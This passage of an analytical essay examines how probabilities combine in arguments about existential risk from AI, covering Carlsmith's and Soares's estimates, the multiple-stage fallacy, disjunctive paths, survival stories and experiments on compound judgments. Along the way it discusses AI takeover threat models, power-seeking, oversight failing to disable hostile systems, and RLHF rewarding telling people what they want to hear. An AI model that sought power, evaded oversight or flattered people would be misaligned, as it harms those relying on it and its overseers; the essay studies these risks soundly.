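Soares's total is about seventeen times Carlsmith's, the product of a factor of 1.3 at the first stage, 2.7 at the second and 4.75 at the third. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether people could recover once dangerous systems were in use. Soares expected people to waste any warning, as he thought they had done with COVID-19, and doubted that AI would do a trillion dollars of damage without going on to kill everyone. Carlsmith answered that much smaller disasters, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island,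 had changed how countries treated nuclear power. But he found the pandemic example fairly compelling and said he had been thinking about raising his number for stage 5.

On the method, Carlsmith replied that arguments differ in how many separate things they require. Winning the lottery and soon afterward being struck by lightning while a shark eats you requires several unrelated events, so multiplying small probabilities is the right way to estimate its chance. If one factor drives several stages, he thinks it should become a stage itself. In the example with a 90 percent chance at each stage, that means adding the stage "the hidden factor is favorable" with a probability of 50 percent, then multiplying by 0.9 six times. Soares agreed that arguments differ in how much they require, but he thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right.

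Carlsmith found it hard to name such a factor for his own argument. The date when AI becomes powerful, the difficulty of making it safe and the quality of governments' response don't obviously have a common cause. His best candidate was that pessimists like Yudkowsky might be right about AI in general. Anyone who saw the first few of the pessimists' predictions come true should trust the rest more, even if no stage causes another.

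Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from a dozen people, including Soares, and most of them estimated all six stages. Their totals ran from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, examined whether reviewers who gave one stage a high probability tended to give the others high probabilities too. The correlation was positive for 13 of the 15 pairs of stages. If each sign were an independent coin toss, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4 percent of the time.

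However, as the post acknowledges, the signs aren't independent, because each stage appears in five of the pairs. There were only about a dozen reviewers, and the post's author left one out. The author also filled in several missing numbers for Soares by splitting his 95 percent figures evenly across stages. This gave Soares, the most pessimistic reviewer, high values on nearly every stage, which pushes the correlations upward. The author says the result deserves almost no trust and serves mainly as an illustration.

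Even a solid correlation would show only that some people are more worried than others at every stage, not that the stages cause one another or that any reviewer forgot to condition on the earlier ones. A correlation does matter when combining the reviews. If one reviewer gives all six stages 90 percent and another gives them all 10 percent, their overall probabilities average 27 percent. Someone who first averaged the two reviewers at each stage would get 50 percent every time and an overall probability of 1.6 percent. It's safer to multiply each reviewer's numbers before averaging.

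A panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, also reviewed the argument later. Their probabilities for the last three stages were 25, 5 and 40 percent, which give at most 0.5 percent for the whole argument, even if the first three stages are certain. Yet the panel's probability for all six stages together was 1 percent. Combining the forecasters' answers separately for each stage may be one reason for the mismatch.

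The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total among the dozen reviews, with probabilities of 0.1 percent for stage 3 and 0.5 percent for stage 5. With Carlsmith's 40 percent at both stages, Thorstad's total would have been about 0.7 percent, so nearly all of the difference comes from those two judgments. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad has since criticized an assumption behind both stages, the instrumental convergence thesis. This is roughly the claim that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of the thesis and that none of the leading defenses establishes a version that strong.

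Carlsmith treats the thesis as background rather than a stage, but his third, fourth and fifth stages all become more likely if it is true. This makes it a good candidate for a hidden factor, and a better one than general trust in pessimists, because people can argue about it directly. Thorstad's criticism wouldn't by itself justify a number as low as 0.1 percent, because a thesis that lacks a good defense may still be true.

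### Is the multiplication at fault?

The chain rule is a theorem, so if the stages are necessary and the conditional probabilities are right, their product is right, however many stages there are. Anyone who thinks a total is too low should therefore be able to point to a stage that isn't necessary or a probability that is too low.

Yudkowsky did not always do this. His other example of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". He accused Kaufman of using unconditional probabilities and ignoring other routes. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that his numbers were conditional, as a footnote in the original post had explained. For instance, he had thought that simulating a person's brain was unlikely to be too expensive, because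 a society that had got that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers. He also knew of no other route with a significant chance of success.

Kaufman accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that it is very hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He later corrected his first version, which had included so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75 percent chance of failure.

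Kaufman defends the method with the example of conversion funnels, which companies use to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, choosing a product and paying. He says estimating each step works much better than guessing the final rate directly. In a Facebook discussion of his post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used staged estimates all the time.

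These are real successes, but a company can measure the rate at each step of a funnel among the people who reached that step. If 200 of 1,000 visitors choose a product and 50 of those 200 pay, the rate for the second step is 25 percent. Nobody has a record of worlds that reached Carlsmith's stage 4, so the estimator has to imagine such a world, and Yudkowsky and Kaufman agree that people do this badly.

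Two examples, one of which Yudkowsky partly misread, are too few to support his conclusion that nobody should reason this way. As Carlsmith notes, a possible bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and estimating the conclusion directly can hide how many things it requires. It is more useful to merge neighboring stages, estimate the combined stage afresh, and see whether the total changes, as it did for Soares.

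### Ten stages to transformative AI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use the method to reach a more reassuring conclusion in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 between about 10 and 45 percent. Under the contest's demanding definition, people must be able to train the AI quickly and affordably to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this transformative AGI and list ten things that must happen first.

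| Stage, by 2043 | Their probability | Later events that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People invent the algorithms | 60% | Progress in what AI can do |
| 2. AI learns new tasks faster than people do | 40% | The time AI takes to pick up skills that people spend years learning |
| 3. Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% | The computing needed per task, and the efficiency of chips |
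| 4. Companies make good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% | Robots doing varied physical work |
| 5. Chip and electricity production grow massively | 46% | New chip factories and power plants |
| 6. Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | New laws and bans |
| 7. AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | Decisions to slow down because of what AI does or advises |
| 8. War doesn't derail progress | 70% | Above all, whether China invades Taiwan |
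| 9. Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | Outbreaks, natural or engineered |
| 10. Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | A collapse in investment |

The product is 0.4 percent. The first five stages multiply to about 1.1 percent, and the chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment is about 38 percent.

The estimate depends mostly on the third number, which covers running costs. The first two numbers look too low now, because AI has advanced very quickly since 2023, but treating both of those stages as certain would raise the total only to 1.7 percent. Treating the third as certain too would raise it to 10.4 percent, which is inside the judges' range. Readers who reject the estimate because AI has become so capable have not yet addressed running costs.

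Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their estimate of running costs on the human brain, which they guessed performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. They gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would need within a factor of 10,000 of that amount. They judged computer hardware to be about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and expected it to improve by no more than a factor of about 100 within 15 years. If evidence showed that very capable systems need far less computation than a brain, it would therefore raise the probability of this stage more than faster chips could.

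Stage 5 should also be more likely if AGI needs little computation, because AGI would then be cheap to run and companies wouldn't need many new chip factories. Invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that AGI needs little computation, in which case stage 3 has a 70 percent chance and stage 5 has a 90 percent chance. Otherwise, their chances are 2.5 and 10 percent. Overall, stage 3 then has a 16 percent chance, the same as in the paper, and stage 5 has a 26 percent chance. But if AGI turns out to be cheap, the chance that it needs little computation rises to 87.5 percent, which raises the chance of stage 5 to 80 percent.

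Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did raise their stage 5 estimate to 46 percent for this kind of reason, and say their unconditional estimate would have been substantially lower. They may not have raised it enough, but even using 80 percent would bring their total to only 0.7 percent. A hidden factor would have to affect many more of the stages to justify the judges' estimates.

An early breakthrough in algorithms might make each later stage much more likely. People who invent the algorithms for AGI in 2028 would have 15 years to make it cheap, build robots and expand chip production by 2043, compared with one year if they invent them in 2042. AI that could design chips, robots and factories would strengthen this connection, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI would speed up hardware progress much.

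In some of their stages the dependence runs the other way. They think AGI would make war and regulation more likely, because rival countries would feel threatened and workers would fear for their jobs. They therefore lowered the probabilities of those stages, which is also correct conditioning. When a risk is spread over the whole period, time that passes without the event raises the stage's probability a little. If the 30 percent risk of a derailing war were spread evenly over 20 years, four years without one would raise that stage from 70 to about 75 percent.

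The authors concede that any framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They defend themselves against the charges that they ignored parallel routes and used unconditional probabilities, but they don't list reluctance to give high probabilities as a possible error. Their ten probabilities have the same product as ten stages at about 58 percent each. Someone who believed the overall chance was 45 percent would need about 92 percent for each stage, which sounds overconfident for any one of them. But any event with ten necessary stages must have probabilities about that high to have an even chance of happening.

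The 0.4 percent figure also doesn't estimate how safe the world is until 2043. An AI could do great harm without being cheaper than a human worker or having good robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves say that cost is irrelevant to scenarios in which a superintelligence designs a single devastating weapon, and they consider AGI a potential threat to humanity's existence. Several of their stages are needed only to meet the contest's definition, so reusing their total in an argument about catastrophe would add stages that catastrophe doesn't require.

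### The exchange over Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 percent

Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about the danger of superintelligence. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and reached a much lower risk in five stages:

1. People build superintelligent AI at some point (90 percent).
2. Ordinary training fails to prevent catastrophic misalignment (30 percent).
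3. More sophisticated alignment methods fail too (30 percent).
4. People don't shut the AI down after a near miss (40 percent).
5. The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80 percent).

These probabilities multiply to 2.6 percent, a risk the blogger calls insane for humanity to accept. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, published a reply accusing him of all three parts of the multiple-stage fallacy.

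Bentham's Bulldog had expected this objection. In the passage Harms quotes, he says that he conditioned each stage's probability on the earlier stages, and that people can also go wrong by failing to multiply probabilities. He contrasts his stages with Silver's, arguing that a Trump who had passed three stages would very likely pass the rest, but that a misaligned AI that gives no warning might still fail to kill everyone.

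That distinction is fair for the last stage, but it doesn't hold between the second and third. If ordinary training fails, alignment is probably harder than people had hoped, so better methods are less likely to work. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that alignment is easy, in which case ordinary training and better methods each work 95 percent of the time. If it is hard, ordinary training works 20 percent of the time and better methods 40 percent. Ordinary training then succeeds 70 percent of the time overall, as Bentham's Bulldog thinks. After it has failed, better methods succeed only 46 percent of the time, whereas he gives them 70 percent. Using 46 percent in his chain raises the total from 2.6 to 4.7 percent. The numbers are invented, but giving two closely related stages the same 70 percent suggests that he may have updated too little. The corrected total is still very far from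 Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate.

Harms also questioned what some of the stages meant. Bentham's Bulldog told him that the 10 percent estimate for never building superintelligence extended into the very distant future and included the possibility of a global ban. Harms objected to counting a ban as a reason for a low p(doom), since he and his colleagues want people to enact one. Someone deciding whether to support a ban needs to know the risk if people do build superintelligence. Bentham's Bulldog's other estimates put that risk at 2.9 percent.

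The second stage caused a more basic misunderstanding. Bentham's Bulldog had written that "RLHF" might be enough to prevent misalignment. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate an AI's answers and developers train it to produce answers that get high ratings. Harms argued that this rewards telling people what they want to hear, and that developers might not use it to build superintelligence. A reader pointed out that the blogger probably meant ordinary alignment methods in general, and Harms added a note saying that much of the section might therefore fail. The misunderstanding occurred even though the two had spoken directly and agreed on a paraphrase of all five stages, which mentioned RLHF by name.

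They also disagree about the evidence for that stage. Bentham's Bulldog had written that existing AI models are friendly. Harms replied that several have behaved badly, and that the rest only look friendly because they are too weak to do serious harm. Bentham's Bulldog answered that it mattered more that the models weren't agentic, meaning they did little on their own initiative. If so, their good behavior is weaker evidence of how a system that acts on its own would behave.

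Harms also points to other routes, such as people using AI to kill, or humanity slowly losing influence without any takeover. The blogger had estimated misuse separately, at 8 percent, so his 2.6 percent figure did not cover all the danger from AI.

Another of Harms's objections applies to alarming arguments too. Bentham's Bulldog had written of taking "the outside view on each step", which means judging each step by a general impression of how uncertain such things are. Harms imagines someone applying this to superintelligence for each of the next hundred years. A 99 percent chance of surviving any given year seems a modest estimate, but it implies a 63 percent chance that everyone dies within the century. The mistake is to use the same number for 2093 as for 2026, even though surviving that long would be strong evidence that the systems were safe. If there were a 20 percent chance that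 superintelligence carried a 5 percent risk every year, and an 80 percent chance that it carried none, the first year's risk would still be 1 percent, but the risk over the century would be about 20 percent.

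## Adding up several paths to the same outcome

In Harms's example, the same disaster could happen in any of a hundred years. Many arguments about AI have this form, but they list different routes to catastrophe instead of different years. To combine their probabilities, we need to know how much the routes overlap.

Suppose someone lists five paths and gives each a 5 percent chance. The chance that at least one of them happens could be:

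- 25 percent, if no two paths can happen together. This is the simple sum, and the total can never be higher.
- 22.6 percent, if the paths are independent. The chance of escaping each path is 95 percent, so the chance of escaping all five is 0.95⁵, or 77.4 percent.
- 5 percent, if the paths always happen together. The total can never be lower than the probability of the likeliest path.

Adding small risks gives nearly the same answer as treating them as independent. Adding larger ones can give an impossible total. Five paths at 30 percent each add up to 150 percent, but the chance that at least one of them leads to the outcome is 83 percent if they are independent and 30 percent if they overlap completely.

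Paths often overlap because they share a cause. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that governments fail to regulate AI at all. If they fail, each of the five paths has a 32 percent chance, and otherwise each has a 2 percent chance. Each path still has a 5 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls from 22.6 percent, the figure for independent paths, to 17.2 percent, because the disasters tend to happen together. A hidden shared factor also makes a chain of stages more probable, as it did in the example based on Trump's nomination. People who overlook shared causes will therefore tend to underestimate the probability of a chain and overestimate the probability that at least one of several paths occurs.

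A version of the chain rule handles any amount of overlap:

P(at least one) = 1 − P(not A) × P(not B given not A) × P(not C given neither A nor B)

Each path counts only in futures where the paths listed above it haven't happened. In the regulation example, if the first path hasn't happened, governments are less likely to have failed, so the chance of the second path falls from 5 to about 4.1 percent.

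### Soares's list of things that must go right

Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance that misaligned AI ruins the world within our lifetimes above 90 percent. People had kept telling him that he seemed to think humanity would somehow hit the narrow target of catastrophe. He thinks survival is the narrow target, because it requires about fifteen things to go right. They fall into three groups:

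- The world has to leave room for a rescue. There must be some way to use an early, controllable AGI to prevent the world's destruction. A leading organization must know of it and accept it, and must have time to build, align and deploy the system. That probably takes either a lead of several years or unusually cautious rivals. Governments must not get in the way.
- Researchers have to solve alignment well enough. They must have a central role in how AGI gets built, foresee every lethal problem in time to solve it, and work productively. They must also be able to build on one another's work without long delays, or else have plenty of time. And they must do much of the work before there is an AGI to study, unless the world can hold off deploying a misaligned one.
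- The organization that gets there first has to behave well. Its teams must care about alignment in the right way, its managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff must notice warning signs. The team must not split up, and it must not leak the technology or the insights behind it.

In this model, humanity must meet all fifteen requirements to avoid ruin. If the requirements were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be 21 percent. At 86 percent each, it would be about 10 percent, roughly the upper limit of Soares's estimate. A reader who thinks each requirement will probably be met can therefore still be about as pessimistic as Soares about the outcome.

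The chance of surviving several independent catastrophes is the product of the chances of surviving each one, so the lowest chances deserve the most attention. Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths give the example of two such catastrophes, one that people have a 4 percent chance of surviving and another that they have a 40 percent chance of surviving. Raising the 4 percent to 9 does more good than raising the 40 percent to 80, because it brings the chance of surviving both to 3.6 percent instead of 3.2.

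Soares expected the objection that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy himself and so underestimating the chance of survival. He agrees that the requirements for survival are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. He writes that listing more problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, but he thinks that chance is small.

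His conclusion therefore depends much more on that one judgment than on the length of the list. Suppose a competent humanity would have a 98 percent chance of meeting each requirement, and an incompetent one would have almost no chance of meeting them all. A competent humanity would then have a 74 percent chance of meeting all fifteen and surviving. The overall chance of survival would be below 10 percent only if the chance of competence were below about 14 percent. Someone who put the chance of competence at 50 percent would get a 37 percent chance of survival from the same list.

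Soares's main evidence of incompetence is the US government's response to COVID-19. He says the government banned private testing and confiscated protective equipment that states had bought. He also cites the small share of AI research on alignment in 2022. The pandemic example is evidence of how governments act in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence of whether engineers at an AI company can recognize a fake solution.

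He also admits that the requirements "aren't totally disjunctive". For example, a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team or poor coordination between countries. In that case, some of the failures on his list would not be enough to cause ruin.

A commenter called titotal objected that Soares had left out a premise, that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. However likely it is, this premise belongs in the calculation, because ruin requires both a failure on the list and a victory for the AI. With a 95 percent chance of a failure and a 50 percent chance that the AI then wins, the total is 47.5 percent. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is poor at science and leaves AI a great deal of room to do better. His example was Go, where AI went from its first win against a human professional to being unbeatable in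 about a year, and a later system surpassed 2,500 years of human play after about 72 hours of practice against itself. Bensinger calls this a strong hint, not a proof. A Go program can easily practice millions of games, but an AI can't rehearse a takeover of the world that way.

### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

The Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how splitting an outcome into paths can make it look too probable, which is the opposite of Yudkowsky's fallacy. This error can happen in three ways.

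People may overestimate the probability of each path. The post suggests that they find middling probabilities reasonable, so they don't notice small overestimates, which add up. If ten independent paths each have a 2 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 18 percent. Someone who gives each path 5 percent gets 40 percent, although each estimate is only three percentage points too high.

They may also add up the probabilities of paths that overlap. The post says that the fallacy requires overestimated components, but overlap can make the total too high even when every component's estimate is correct.

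According to the post, people usually don't add anything up. They say that the case for some outcome "is disjunctive" and leave the listener to imagine a high total. For example, MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) says the hypothesis that AGI with scientific ability can quickly outperform humans "has a disjunctive character", because any one of many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough.

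The passage gives no probability for any of these advantages, and they may not be independent. If scientific progress depends mostly on slow physical experiments, an AI that thinks faster and one that is better at mathematics could both be delayed by the same experiments. A long list of advantages adds little support if one bottleneck would block them all, though the hypothesis could still be true.

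As the post points out, not every disjunctive argument commits the fallacy. Calling Soares's argument disjunctive therefore doesn't refute it, just as counting the stages in Carlsmith's argument doesn't refute that one. Soares gives a total but no numbers for his fifteen requirements, and he acknowledges that they are correlated. Critics who think he is too pessimistic therefore need to show which requirements are easier than he believes, or that humanity is more competent than he thinks.

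### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn Soares's arrangement around. They describe four ways humanity could survive, any one of which is enough:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
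- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Survival is now the "or", so doom requires all four to fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimate each story's chance of success on the assumption that the ones before it have failed, then multiply the chances of failure. They work through several sets of numbers to show how much the answer varies:

| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom | Survival |
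|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 93.75% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 34.4% |

They conclude that the chance of doom is significant, at least 5 percent or so, because each story faces serious difficulties. A ban, for instance, requires the whole world to agree even though every country and company would gain by continuing. Even someone who is 80 percent confident that one of the plateaus will save humanity must be at least 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight will if neither plateau does, to keep the chance of doom below 5 percent.

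Their numbers cover a few thousand years, so a ban would have to last that long. They include extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world where AI rules and people keep a good deal of personal freedom. A shorter period or a different definition could change every column of the table.

Listing ways to survive instead of ways to fail doesn't change the logic, but it changes the estimate people reach when they have no strong opinion and say 50 percent for each item. Four survival stories at 50 percent each, any one of which would be enough, give a 6 percent chance of doom, while four requirements at 50 percent each, all of which must be met, give a 94 percent chance. The person has expressed only ignorance in both cases, so the difference comes from the form of the list.

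How large a disagreement looks also depends on whether we compare estimates of doom or of survival. Cappelen and colleagues write that the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That is actually the ratio for doom, which the pessimist puts at 65.61 percent and the optimist at 0.01 percent. For survival, the ratio is only about 2.9 (99.99 percent for the optimist against 34.39 percent for the pessimist).

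They chose to focus on survival partly because it puts the burden of proof on skeptics, who must then explain how humanity will survive. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed a reassuring argument about checkpoints that has the same form. A list of four or five ways to survive can support optimism or pessimism, depending on how likely each one is. Both sides therefore have to estimate those likelihoods, regardless of who has the burden of proof.

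Omitting a survival story makes the estimate of doom too high, just as omitting a path to disaster makes it too low. Cappelen and colleagues therefore suggest adding an "other" story. If it had a 30 percent chance of working after the other four had failed, the pessimist's estimate would drop from 65.6 to 45.9 percent, and the moderate optimist's from 6.25 to about 4.4 percent, which is below their 5 percent threshold.

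Making one story more likely can also make another less likely. In one of the paper's scenarios, a safety technology stops a powerful AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Suppose that, in the moderate optimist's row, better safety technology raises the chance that oversight works from 50 to 60 percent but lowers the chance of a ban from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of doom then rises slightly, from 6.25 to 6.5 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why it isn't safe to change one estimate without reconsidering the others.

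Soares and Cappelen et al. can both be right about the form of the problem because most of Soares's fifteen requirements belong inside the alignment story. Humanity survives if technical barriers hold, a ban lasts, everything on a list like Soares's goes well, or oversight works. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* classifies Carlsmith's model as an "and" and Soares's as an "or", but notes that real disasters can combine the two. Suppose a lasting ban has a 20 percent chance and, without one, Soares's requirements have a 21 percent chance of being met. Ignoring technical barriers and oversight, the chance of survival is then about 37 percent. The length of Soares's list has less effect on this estimate for someone who thinks a lasting ban is more likely.

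### Harms that are only fatal together

In all of these lists, each path is supposed to be enough by itself. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that this leaves out accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Most writing about existential risk from AI concerns what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover by a superintelligence.

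Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Convincing fakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids. Democracies spy on their citizens much as dictatorships do, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust their institutions riot, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

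No single AI system in this story threatens humanity's existence. Carlsmith's chain leaves the story out because the story doesn't require an AI that seeks power. A list of sufficient paths could also miss it, because someone who asked of each disruption whether it could end civilization would answer no every time and put the total risk at zero.

Suppose there are five such disruptions, each with a 30 percent chance, and society collapses only if at least four of them happen. If they are independent, the chance of collapse is about 3 percent. Now suppose they share a cause, so that half the time each has a 55 percent chance and half the time each has a 5 percent chance. Each still has a 30 percent chance overall, but the chance of collapse rises to about 13 percent. A shared cause lowered the total for the five sufficient paths, but it raises it here because several things must go wrong together.

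Kasirzadeh compares this kind of risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total does not. The "Scenario 100" example, which Kasirzadeh doesn't discuss, also depended on a combination, since lower emissions were enough to produce the outcome only with a strong climate response. According to *compound existential risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, climate change may pose only a small existential risk by itself, but it could also raise international tensions and so set off an AI race.

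Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. The step from catastrophe to permanent loss, which Sienicki and Sienicki treat as a separate claim, still needs its own argument and probability estimate. Kasirzadeh also responds to the objection that accumulating harms are too complex to predict, saying that researchers should monitor them for warning signs and simulate how they interact. That would help, but the path has no good probability estimate until somebody does it.

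*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes a related argument in three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact and do much more damage than they would separately, and the result will be a catastrophe. Bales aims to show only that this is plausible enough to deserve attention. The paper deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong and sets aside, for example, the possibility that AI helps defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers.

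Bales also assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to keep up with, and that no AI agent has insatiable goals. Anyone adding this path to a total has to multiply its risk by the chance that those assumptions hold. If that chance is 60 percent, and a polycrisis would then have a 5 percent chance of ending in existential catastrophe, the path contributes 3 percentage points. The other 40 percent of futures may include takeovers by insatiable agents, which belong under another path.

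### Testing a list of paths

Four questions can expose most of the errors in a list:

- Is each path enough to cause the stated outcome?
- Are the paths distinct, or does the list count some futures twice?
- Do they share a cause?
- Does each path have a number?

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by a writer with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, has a good list to try them on. It names five families of bad outcomes: catastrophic misuse, loss of control to AI, a few people seizing power, a shift of world power toward authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine.

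The outcome in the essay is that AI goes very badly for the United States or for humanity at large. A world dominated by an authoritarian China would count, but it would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. The families may all be sufficient for that outcome, but a reader would have to check each one again before using it to estimate the risk of extinction. The hot mess is sufficient only as a combination, since its ingredients are by definition less than catastrophic.

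The essay says that its families are not mutually exclusive, and it describes the hot mess as a mixture of "none of the above" and "all of the above". In its example, job losses turn the public against AI, terrorists use AI in an attack, and the US government restricts new models to laboratories and national security. China starts a secret program, and eventually one side strikes first. A careless reader could count this future three times, under misuse, geopolitics and hot mess. The number of families is also partly a matter of taste. Bales points out that one could divide the harm from disinformation into harm from Monday's disinformation and harm from Tuesday's. Splitting a path like this makes the list longer without making the outcome more likely, so a good check is to merge similar paths and see whether the total changes.

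A shared cause can also make one path less likely and another more likely. Restricting access to powerful models might reduce misuse but help a small group seize power, and the essay treats this conflict between control and distribution as a central problem. If a restriction cut the chance of catastrophic misuse from 5 to 2 percent but raised the chance of a seizure of power from 4 to 8 percent, the sum of the two would rise from 9 to 10 percent, even though the policy would look successful to someone who considered only misuse.

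The essay doesn't assign probabilities to its five families, but its author guesses that things will more likely than not go well, and that if AI goes badly, it will be through a hot mess. These guesses limit the probabilities a reader can give each family. Suppose the chance of a bad outcome is 20 percent, each bad future counts under only one family, and hot mess accounts for at least half of that chance. The other four families then share at most 10 percentage points. A reader who had given each of those four a 10 percent chance would have to lower those numbers, accept a much higher total, or disagree with the author about the hot mess.

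## What experiments show about judging chains and lists

A reader who gives four kinds of AI disaster a 10 percent chance each is probably relying on intuition. Psychologists have tested such intuitions since at least the 1950s by asking people to judge events made up of several smaller ones. Their subjects bet on marbles, read about invented people and estimated how likely various causes were when a car wouldn't start. None of the experiments described here involved AI, so applying their results to AI arguments is an inference.

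### Betting on runs and repeated chances

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between bets. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, give the details:

- Draw one marble from a bag that is half red, and win if it is red. The chance is 50 percent.
- Draw seven times from a bag that is 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time, and win if all seven are red. The chance is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent.
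- Draw seven times from a bag that is 10 percent red, and win if at least one is red. The chance is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 percent.

Most people preferred the run of seven reds to the single draw, and the single draw to the seven tries for a rare red marble, choosing the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to anchoring, which means starting from a number already in view, here 90 or 10 percent, and not moving far enough away from it. Even an irrelevant number can have this effect. When Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations, the median answer was 25 percent if the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45 percent if it had stopped at 65.

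The chances of winning the marble bets differed by only two percentage points, so choosing the worse bet made little difference. The bets show the direction of the error, but not its size.

Multiplying the stages' probabilities avoids this error, but the answer may look wrong. The ten probabilities in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for transformative AI average 64 percent, and someone who skims them may find the product of 0.4 percent absurdly low. That reaction isn't good evidence of a multiple-stage fallacy, because Bar-Hillel's results suggest that even the correct product of a long chain would look too low to most people.

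Anchoring should make a list of dangers seem less threatening than it is. If five independent dangers each have a 5 percent chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 22.6 percent, but people will tend to guess a number too close to 5 percent. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a similar problem with seat belts. About one car trip in 3.5 million killed the person making it, and one in 100,000 caused a disabling injury. Over 40,000 trips, or about fifty years of driving, the chances rise to 1 percent and 33 percent. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime risk were more favorable to seat belts than people who considered a single trip.

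### Why a detailed story can seem more likely

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a philosophy student she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The students were asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second. The second statement can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging a combination of events more probable than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman think the students judged how well each statement fitted the description of Linda and treated that as its probability.

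They found the same error in forecasts. In April 1982 they asked one group of students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that a California earthquake would cause such a flood. The average estimates (geometric means) were 2.2 percent for a flood from any cause and 3.1 percent for one caused by an earthquake.

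Professional forecasters did no better. At a conference in Istanbul that July, one group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension at 0.47 percent, more than three times as high. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely a suspension would be after an invasion, P(B given A), and that this much higher number raises their estimate of the chance that both events happen, P(A and B).

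Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students thought a businessman under investigation was more likely to have killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police than to have killed an employee at all. In problems like this one, the effect tended to appear when the added cause explained the event well, seemed fairly likely in itself, and would not have occurred to people immediately.

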